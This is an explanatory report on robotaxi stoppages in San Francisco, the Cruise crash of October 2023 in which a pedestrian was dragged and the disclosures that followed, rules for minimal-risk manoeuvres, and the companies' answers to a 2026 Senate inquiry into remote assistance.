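| Almost 600 | The public, city staff, the press and social media | Unplanned stops, erratic driving, interference with transit, street works or emergencies | June 2022 to June 2023 |
| 55 | Fire department staff, in writing | Interference with fire department work | 2023, up to 7 August |
| 177 | Cruise | Stops after which Cruise sent staff to retrieve the car | Disclosed on 7 August 2023 |

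The "almost 600" figure covers both stopped cars and cars that kept moving but drove badly, though it is often taken as a count of stopped cars alone. The city believed it had captured only a fraction of the real number, because most people who encounter a stopped robotaxi never report it. Some reports may also have been mistaken or exaggerated, and the companies had recordings that could have shown which ones were accurate.

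Incident reports rose sharply in March 2023. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) lists 24 incidents in January, 29 in February, 93 in March and 87 in April. Cruise accounted for 154 of these 233 reports, or about 38 a month, up from about 14 a month in the last seven months of 2022. The city did not know how many miles the cars had driven each month, so it could not tell whether each car was doing worse or there were more cars on the streets. Of the Cruise reports that gave a time, 81% fell between 7 pm and 7 am, but without mileage data this may mean either that the cars struggled in the dark or that they mostly drove at night.

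The fire department's count comes from better witnesses, its own firefighters. They first used a general form called "Unusual Occurrence", but in June 2023 the department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023). The total rose from 18 documented cases at the end of May to 39 in late June and 55 in early August. The increase may partly reflect better recording, since a dedicated form may have prompted crews to report cases they would previously have let pass. Even so, 55 cases in seven months is a lot for two companies with a few hundred cars.

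Cruise's count of 177 stops excludes those its staff resolved remotely. The company said the 177 took 14 minutes each to resolve on average, or about 41 hours in total. City officials objected that nobody knew whether Cruise measured from when the car stopped or from when it decided to send someone. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, dismissed the problem as "a 15-minute traffic delay" weighed against a large public benefit. The city answered that a fire can double in size in a minute, and that one blocked tram can disrupt the network for hours.

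### The vote of 10 August 2023

Both companies could already offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and they wanted to charge for them. Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in limited areas between 10 pm and 6 am, while Waymo could charge only with a safety driver aboard (CPUC, 2023). Formally, the vote was mostly about fares, but fares gave the companies a reason to grow. Vogt had said in July that Cruise would expand its fleet of 390 driverless cars to several times that size within six months.

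San Francisco asked the commission to expand the service in stages, to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to require data on unplanned stops. It also disputed that Cruise had a good safety record, counting four injury crashes in about 790,000 miles, a rate 6.3 times the national average.

The CPUC rejected that comparison in its decision on Cruise, *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). The sample was small, and the national average covers every type of road, including quiet rural ones. Three of the four crashes involved a car with a safety driver, and in three of them another road user hit the Cruise car from behind. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap, since the 95% interval for Cruise's rate, based on four crashes, is about 140 to 1,300 crashes per 100 million miles, and the national figure is 80. But the national figure counts injured people rather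 than crashes and includes motorways, so the comparison cannot show whether Cruise drove worse than people do in San Francisco.

The commission agreed that the stoppages were hazardous but declined to act on them. It said that its 2020 rules set no performance threshold, that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for judging how well the cars drove, and that the city's "anecdotes" were not a robust enough set of facts. Supporters, including groups for blind and disabled people, had stressed independence, safety and the local economy.

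The commissioners approved both requests three to one. Commissioner John Reynolds reasoned that the companies had met the rules. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted the companies to explain the unexpected stops first. Her argument was stronger on this point, because the commission did not require the companies to report such stops and the city could have offered little except anecdotes.

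On 16 August, the city asked the commission to suspend the approvals. The next day, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was answering a call with its lights and sirens on, injuring the car's passenger. The Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, roughly half its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

### Choosing where to stop

From the engineers' point of view, the system was working as designed in many of these stoppages. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause because the software takes the cautious option when it cannot determine the safest path. A minimal-risk manoeuvre begins with this kind of pause, and what the car should do next depends on what triggered the manoeuvre.

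A robotaxi may begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre because of a fault, such as a dead sensor, a failing computer or a puncture, which may leave it without some of the equipment it needs to manoeuvre carefully. It may also have reached the edge of its operational design domain, for instance because of fog. If it has lost its link to the company, its sensors and brakes usually still work, but it cannot get advice from a remote assistant. It may also have met a scene that neither the software nor a remote assistant can resolve. In that case the whole vehicle may be sound, but the software cannot find a path that it rates as safe enough.

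The easiest manoeuvre is to brake to a stop in the current lane. From 25 mph, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared stops in under six seconds and about 31 metres. The car needs working brakes and steering, and enough perception to avoid hitting whatever is ahead.

Pulling over is harder because the car must find a legal space at the kerb or on a shoulder, check for cyclists and overtaking cars, and perhaps cross another lane. In a dense city the kerb is often full of parked cars, so there may be no space within reach.

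The most demanding option is to drive on to a side street, a car park or the depot. Covering 200 metres at 10 mph takes about 45 seconds, roughly eight times as long as stopping in lane. The software has to perceive and plan correctly the whole way, and must also assess whether the fault will get worse before the car arrives.

Stopping immediately limits how long faulty software controls a moving car, but it shifts the risk to other people. NHTSA noted in a defect investigation that many rear-end crashes appeared to follow sudden and unnecessary stops by automated vehicles. On 10 March 2023, two drivers collided in San Francisco while trying to get past a disabled Cruise car. A stopped car may also block an ambulance. If an emergency vehicle used a street once every 12 hours on average, a hypothetical rate, the chance of one arriving during a 14-minute blockage would be only about 2%, but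 the expected number of arrivals across 177 such blockages would be between three and four. The rate would be far higher on a street beside a fire station.

A longer manoeuvre avoids much of this if the software is working properly. A car that has only lost its signal and still has working sensors should normally leave the lane before stopping, and the clusters of stopped cars in 2022 are hard to defend on safety grounds. If the sensors cannot detect what is to the car's right, stopping at once is better than pulling right. However, the software has to diagnose its own condition and may get it wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise car's software misinterpreted a collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging a pedestrian who was trapped underneath.

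### What the rules ask for

SAE J3016 settles little here, since it neither ranks these options nor sets a time limit.

The European Union goes further in Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires the car to slow to a stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe, and must warn its occupants and other road users, for example with hazard lights. It may set off again only after its self-checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. This restart rule would be directly relevant to the Chandler van, which kept driving away from its rescuers. The phrase "the safest possible place" still leaves open the Stanford essay's question of whether the software's own limits excuse a stop in the lane.

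The older UN rule, Regulation 157, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways with a person available to take over. If that person does not respond, the car in the basic case slows down within its lane, with the same braking target and its hazard lights on. That is a reasonable minimum when a driver can move the car afterwards, but a robotaxi has no driver. A newer UN regulation, which was in the last stages of adoption in 2026, covers automated driving systems generally, including those in vehicles without a driver. It relies less on a prescribed manoeuvre and more on the manufacturer's evidence that its system falls back safely.

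California's 2018 regulations define the minimal-risk condition loosely, as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when its automated system fails, so a car can comply while blocking a street. The state has since added rules for dealing with the consequences of a stop. A law in effect since July 2026 requires companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency services and to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official's electronic request. Police can also issue the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In 2023, they had no way to do this for moving violations.

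## San Francisco, 2 October 2023: a pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Less than two months after California let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, one of its cars ran over a woman and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. City officials had complained all summer about Cruise cars blocking the road, but this car caused harm by pulling over to clear the lane.

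Cruise commissioned two investigations, which supply most of the public evidence. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed why the car behaved as it did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report has many redactions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports into one timeline. Koopman, who works on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

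### The collision

At 9:29 pm, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street side by side on a green light. The robotaxi was in the right-hand lane and had no passengers. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

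The times and speeds below come from Exponent, except for the first two speeds, which Koopman read off one of its graphs.

| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps on to the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
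| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The software had detected the pedestrian more than half a minute before the collision and had tracked her correctly. As she stood in front of the Nissan, it predicted paths for her and the car that were consistent with a crash. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's route, and the robotaxi carried on because neither path conflicted with that route.

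Koopman also criticises the car's acceleration a few seconds earlier. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching someone on a crossing to slow down or take other action necessary to protect them.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. In its summary, however, Exponent says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking.

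A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent assumes that a driver takes two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who began reacting when the Nissan hit her would therefore have started braking between 0.9 seconds before reaching her and 0.1 seconds after, so only the quickest would have been in time.

### Why the car moved again

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The decision to move again depended mainly on where the software located the woman, and much less on whether it classified her as a pedestrian.

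The software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It still detected something in the road ahead, braked for it and registered a collision. To choose its response to a collision, Cruise's software put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group, and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, in another along with anything unidentified. It therefore treated whatever it had hit as a possible person, so its failure to recognise the woman made no difference at this stage.

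The system then used the object's tracked position just before the impact to work out which part of the car had made contact. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car, and so low, that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. Without a consistent track, the system placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Cruise's software ranked collisions by how likely they were to have injured someone, and it chose a stopping manoeuvre to match. A frontal impact with a pedestrian would have triggered an emergency stop. The supposed side impact ranked as less severe and triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane nearest the kerb before it parks. The distinction has some logic, since a person who hits the side of a car is less likely to end up under it, and moving out of traffic may prevent a second crash.

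The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore did not classify the car's position as a valid place to stop, and the car drove on to find one. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the side-impact error. Exponent calls that error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor.

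Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The manoeuvre ran as Cruise had designed it, but the car had misinterpreted the scene. Koopman classes this as a "functional insufficiency", a term from the safety standard ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when a system works as intended but its design cannot handle the situation. Testing each component for faults would not have revealed the problem.

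A camera on the left side provided better evidence, showing the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, and nothing in the design required it, before moving, to account for the object it had hit.

The car stopped because her body interfered with its wheels. About 3.8 seconds after the impact, the left front wheel began to spin and the traction control intervened. The left rear wheel, where her leg was caught, also stopped matching the speed of the others. The software never registered that somebody was underneath. At 5.8 seconds, it treated the mismatch as a malfunction and began a stop that took another three seconds. Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that Cruise had designed this response to slow the car gradually. Without the mismatch, the car might have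 continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

SAE International defines the minimal-risk condition by the risk of a crash, so a pull-over can look like an improvement even as it worsens an existing injury. Koopman argues that the term is at best relative. He says a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be beneath it.

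### What remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds of the collision, the car sent them a three-second recording of it. Within five seconds they also had live video and audio, apparently with a slight delay. In October, a Cruise employee interviewed some of them and noted that one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps". Another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one assistant declined an interview and the other did not reply.

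The assistants had no opportunity to stop the car from setting off, because the software started the pull-over without waiting for anyone's approval. If the connection took the full five seconds, the car had already been moving for more than three seconds when the assistants joined, and it stopped for good less than four seconds later. In that time, an assistant would have had to make sense of a delayed and confusing picture, choose a command and send it. Even a driver sitting in the car could have needed most of that time to react. The public evidence does not establish whether the assistants had a command that would have halted the manoeuvre, or whether anyone tried to use one. Cruise told California's DMV that remote staff gave their input only after the final stop.

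The car started moving before the remote assistants had connected, so their assessment of the accident cannot be why it moved. In internal notes for a meeting with NHTSA, however, a Cruise employee planned to explain that remote assistance had characterised the accident as a "minor collision", for which a pull-over was the permitted response.

The remote link was more useful once the car had stopped. Eight minutes after the collision, rescuers used it to tell the remote assistants to disable the car and keep it still while the woman was being freed. A bystander had called 911, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called or considered calling. He recommends that remote staff alert the emergency services whenever they suspect an injury.

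The rest of the company was also slow to learn what the assistants knew. Cruise's incident team logged the crash as minor, partly based on the assistants' information, and did not raise its severity rating for two hours. At 3:45 the next morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, examined data from the Arizona centre and told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath.

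### What Cruise told the authorities

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. That day, the engineering and safety teams asked whether Cruise should take the fleet off the road until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

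Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at the briefings and wait for questions. Wood presented it from his home computer, and connection problems interrupted it in the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in any of these meetings.

The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended say they showed the whole video, though one remembers it as the DMV does, and a forensic search of Wood's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that the regulators had probably been unable to see the end. It also concluded that the dispute did not matter, because Cruise should have told the regulators what had happened. A meeting that afternoon supports this view. The video played properly for the city's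 transport, police and fire officials, who quickly asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it.

A poor connection does not explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA, which requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise included it in the 30-day report after General Motors (GM) urged it to. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, hours after senior communications staff had learned otherwise. In Cruise's favour, NHTSA received the full video on the afternoon of 3 October.

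Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Some of those employees had heard that a colleague was relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that the firm was working for both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

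### Recall, penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over. Cruise could still test cars in California with safety drivers. A few days later, it paused driverless operations in every city.

On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 automated driving systems. It said a defect in the collision-detection system could make the car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car still on 2 October, and promised to install the update before resuming driverless service.

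Vogt resigned in November. Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Cruise's fines in 2024 totalled about $2.1 million. The company had offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle a case about misleading the commission, and eventually agreed to pay $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, an admission considerably more damaging than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent.

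On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, which ended Cruise's plans for a robotaxi service. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. The crash was therefore not the only cause, but Cruise had by then gone more than a year without driverless service in San Francisco, its main market.

### Should a car always stay put?

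The simplest lesson from the crash is that a robotaxi should never move after a collision. On 2 October, this rule would have prevented the dragging, and its main drawback would have been a blocked lane on a street with a 25 mph limit. It is also closer to what people do. Exponent says an attentive driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises this as a finding that a human would have performed better, but that applies only to the car's second movement.

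Staying put is more dangerous on a faster road. At 65 mph, a driver who takes two to three seconds to react at night covers 58 to 87 metres before starting to brake, compared with 22 to 34 metres at 25 mph. A car stopped just beyond a bend on a freeway could be hit within seconds, endangering its passengers and anyone underneath it. There is even more reason to move a car that has stopped on a railway crossing.

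Whether a robotaxi should move after a crash is less clear when there is a fire. If the robotaxi itself is burning, driving on does little for the passengers, who need the doors to unlock so they can get out. But moving a short distance could save them if the other vehicle in the crash is on fire or leaking fuel.

These dangers limit how long a car can wait, but they do not make it safe to move with somebody underneath. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 20 collisions in which the software loses track of a person-sized object leaves someone under the car, and that a 20-second wait on a city street carries a one in 10,000 chance of a serious second crash. Moving off at once would then be 500 times as likely to injure somebody as waiting. On an unlit freeway where the chance of a second crash was one in 100, it would still be five times as likely. This comparison ignores how bad each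 injury would be, but it suggests that a short wait could be worthwhile even on a fast road.

Koopman proposes that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. Cruise's assistants were connected within five seconds, so the wait can be short if someone is ready to look at the camera images. But the car may have no signal, as happened to Cruise's whole fleet in May 2022, or its cameras may not show what is underneath it. In either case, it would have to stay where it was until someone arrived, unless its sensors detected a more urgent danger.

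Waiting after every bump would also cause more of the stoppages that San Francisco had complained about. Koopman suspects that criticism of those stoppages encouraged Cruise to make its cars move off so quickly. That is plausible, but neither report confirms it.

A narrower rule would avoid some of this drawback. Pulling over is usually sensible after two cars scrape each other, if both are still in view and fit to drive. After hitting anything other than a vehicle, the car would stay still until a person had checked around and beneath it, unless there was an immediate danger such as fire or an approaching train. Cruise could have adopted this rule without better sensors or a corrected map, because its software had already put the object it hit in the same group as pedestrians.

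## What companies told the US Senate about remote assistance in 2026

The Cruise investigation showed what one company's remote staff did on one night, but much less was public about how the rest of the industry used such staff. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which run or develop driverless passenger vehicles. Markey (2026) asked each company 14 questions. He wanted to know how often remote staff step in, where they work, whether they hold driving licences, how long messages take to reach the car, and which crashes the staff had contributed to.

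The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's assistants worked overseas, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The companies replied between 17 February and 26 March, and on 31 March Markey published their letters with a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The report is based mainly on the letters and some follow-up messages, so most of its detail comes from the companies themselves. However, the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and, Waymo says, confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice on remote assistance.

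### How a session works

A remote assistance session starts when the vehicle's software requests one. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says an unusual road closure might prompt a request. Waymo's cars request help when a scene is ambiguous and more context could help, even if the automated driving system could confidently continue alone. A Motional car has usually stopped or is moving very slowly by then.

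A car's request for help goes to a staff member who is free. Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that type, and nobody there watches a particular group of cars in case they need help. Tesla's staff take requests from a queue and cannot connect to a car at will. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but get involved only when a car requests help.

Remote assistants have access to much of what the car's sensors detect. Zoox's tool shows its staff the sights and sounds the ADS detects, along with its next planned action. Motional's cars send some context and a proposed plan. Motional's agents can use the exterior cameras and sensors but receive no images or sound from the cabin.

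Some requests are simple checks, such as whether a Waymo is empty or clean. In others, the agent reviews or suggests a manoeuvre. May Mobility's software can propose a move outside its pre-approved behaviour, which the agent approves or replaces with another suggestion. In Motional's example of a blocked pick-up area, an agent might suggest two consecutive lane changes to reach a clear outer lane. Waymo's agents can suggest a path around an obstacle. At an emergency scene, a Motional agent can direct the car to stop safely while the agent works out what is happening.

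Waymo's agents also confirm whether a collision has happened. The alert should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, but Waymo wrote that the car will pull over with or without their confirmation. Koopman had recommended the opposite after the Cruise dragging. Waymo did not explain in its letter how its cars make sure nobody is underneath before pulling over.

The ADS keeps working on the problem while the agent is thinking, and Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. If an answer comes in time, the ADS checks it against its sensor data and may follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into that path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent again suggests merging, and the car merges. The agent then returns to the pool. Waymo says the average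 time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is credible for some dangers, since a car can detect a cyclist in the path an agent has drawn. But a car often requests help because it is missing information, and then it has little to check the answer against. If it cannot tell which side of a row of cones is closed and the agent picks the closed side, the path may still be physically clear for a long way. In 2021, a Waymo van in Chandler acted on bad guidance. Markey's office cites a newer case in which the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

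### Where the assistants work

The table combines the letters with figures that the companies later gave Markey's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No | None given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
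| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph | None given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool used only in training | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | Worst case 333 ms |

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any given time for some 3,000 cars. Waymo told Senator Markey that its ratio of agents to vehicles was confidential, but those two numbers give an average of about 43 cars per agent. The real ratio varies a good deal, because not every car is on the road at once and not every agent can take every request. The system also relies on requests arriving at different times, which did not happen during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

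About half of the agents work in the Philippines, for outside vendors that Waymo supervises. The US half includes the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. No other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff, and Markey, a Democrat, considers the practice an unnecessary risk. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman from Georgia, is also concerned, and on 16 February he asked the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign-based assistants.

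In his letter, Markey raised the possibility that a hostile group could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. If Waymo's cars work as the company describes, intruders could not steer them. Intruders could still send false answers, which would be as hard for the cars to detect as honest mistakes. Waymo says it encrypts the link, limits each account to the tasks its owner has qualified for, and can move work to another centre.

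Waymo also differs on licences. Its agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Waymo also trains them in local road rules. Every other company requires a US licence, though Motional exempts a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey argues that a foreign licence is no substitute, because the rules of the road differ. His objection has some force when the question is about the law, such as when a car must stop for a school bus, but much less when an agent only has to recognise an empty bag. A licence also certifies that someone can drive, but these agents do not drive. Waymo's certificates for each type of request are more relevant to the job, but the company gave no pass or error rates.

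Training and working hours also vary. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, in classrooms, on a closed course and under supervision. May Mobility trainees start with simulations and a bootcamp lasting several days, then move to live vehicles, at first away from public roads. Waymo suspends an agent's certification as soon as they make a mistake, until they retrain, and recertifies everyone every six months. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night, for three or four days in a row. A May Mobility shift lasts 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. None of the companies offered evidence of how long a person can do this work well.

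### How much the delay matters

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo's figures of 150 and 250 milliseconds are one-way medians, so about half of its messages take longer. Waymo gave no worst case, while May Mobility's is about four times its usual delay.

At 10 mph, a car travels 0.7 metres during the 150-millisecond delay on a US link and 1.1 metres during the 250-millisecond delay on a Philippine one. At 65 mph, it travels 4.4 and 7.3 metres. For someone driving remotely, these distances roughly double, because the picture has to reach them and their command has to travel back. At 65 mph, that comes to 8.7 and 14.5 metres, before counting the person's reaction time. A remote driver also has to steer continuously from a slightly outdated picture, which makes it easy to overcorrect.

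A short delay matters less when the agent is giving advice. If the agent sees that a bag is empty, it will still be empty a quarter of a second later. A suggested path can go out of date, but the ADS checks the road again before following it, and the car is often standing still. If an answer takes five seconds in total, moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would shorten the round trip by about 200 milliseconds, or 4% of the wait.

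Markey's office worries that latency could make remote assistance dangerous. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that no study has established a dangerous delay for advice. It argues that a car in sudden danger may need guidance within tenths of a second. The companies reply that assistants play no part in avoiding collisions. A person who has just joined a session could hardly help avoid one even with no delay.

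The report's stronger point is that several companies' cars pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. Markey's office takes this as evidence that the cars rely on human help. They do, though more to finish trips than to avoid crashes. These two purposes are hard to separate when a car cannot find a safe place to stop, and San Francisco's experience with Cruise showed how often that could happen.

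Waymo also told Markey that distance matters much less than a message's route through the network. Its two US sites are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. But light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres between the Philippines and California. Distance therefore probably explains more than half of the extra delay from the Philippines.

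### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as the "last resort", used rarely and only after everything else has failed. Before that, an operator can nudge the car forwards or backwards, change its destination or reboot its systems. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or an employee to arrive.

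Tesla has reported three crashes with a remote operator in control, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor, an employee on board, asked for support. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*. In May 2026, an operator was trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when the car went on to a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

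The remaining crash happened at a construction site in Austin in January 2026, after a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight on and hit a temporary barricade at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Tesla's filing with NHTSA, does not explain why the operator failed to avoid the barricade. Delay may have contributed, since a car at 9 mph covers four metres every second, but a poor camera view or inattention could also have caused the crash.

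Neither Austin car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both had a safety monitor aboard, so these two cases don't fit well with Tesla's reason for remote driving, which is that it avoids waiting for somebody to arrive.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is true by definition because companies file these reports only after crashes. Three crashes would be much more alarming in 50 remote drives than in 50,000, and Tesla has not disclosed the total. Electrek also reports that Tesla had only three active cars in Houston, and that one of them needed rescuing from a dead end about a month after the service began there.

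Until May 2026, outsiders could not have known that the Austin crashes involved remote driving. Tesla had redacted the narratives in all its robotaxi crash reports, and according to Electrek it was the only operator to do so. In Platform Aeronaut's copy of the January report, the driver type is "None" and the ADS is listed as engaged, so anyone relying on those fields alone would have attributed the crash to the software. The Houston report was the first of 22 in which Tesla listed a remote driver. Markey had asked in February for every crash in which remote staff played a part. Tesla's reply of 26 March did not answer that question, although both Austin crashes had already happened.

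Waymo has built a much more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the US can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph (about nine metres in ten seconds), at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February that it had used the tool only in training, and that it had never used remote driving. It is debatable whether the tool would count as remote driving. Markey said in his letter that it can be hard in practice to distinguish operating a vehicle from giving it specific directives.

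### How often people step in

Markey asked each company how many remote assistance sessions it held per mile or per trip, and in what share of them the human's input changed the car's plan. None of the seven companies gave a figure.

Waymo, May Mobility and Tesla said answering would reveal confidential business information. Waymo argued that the numbers would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. Nuro said a detailed public answer could create security risks, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information, and Aurora called its operational details commercially sensitive. Motional and Zoox gave no reason. May Mobility added that its rate keeps changing and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so comparisons could mislead.

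Some of these objections are reasonable. Waymo says the raw number of requests is not "material", because its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. But Markey also asked for the proportion that changed the car's plan, which would avoid this problem. If companies count differently, regulators could set a common definition. The trade-secret argument is stronger against publication than against disclosure to a regulator. Waymo complained that a letter to a senator might become public without legal protection, and Aurora offered a private briefing.

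Markey sees the rate of help requests as a measure of the cars' "true level of autonomy", but it is an imperfect one. Under SAE International's definitions, a car that does all the driving can still be Level 4 even if it often requests advice. A low rate can even be a bad sign if the cars fail to request help when they should. Tesla is a special case because its operators can take over the driving, which is why Markey's office found its silence especially concerning.

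The rate would be more useful for estimating how many wrong answers a fleet receives. Suppose cars follow an agent's advice once every 100 miles and one answer in 10,000 is wrong (both figures are invented). Waymo was driving about four million miles a week in February, so its cars would act on about four wrong answers a week. If they followed advice only once every 1,000 miles, they would act on one about every two and a half weeks.

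Waymo's staffing figures only slightly narrow the range of possible request rates. With 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 agent-hours a week. If agents spent half of that time on requests and each request took 30 seconds, they would handle about 700,000 requests a week, or one for every six miles the fleet drives. The actual number could be far lower if agents spend most of their time waiting, or much higher if a typical request takes only a few seconds.

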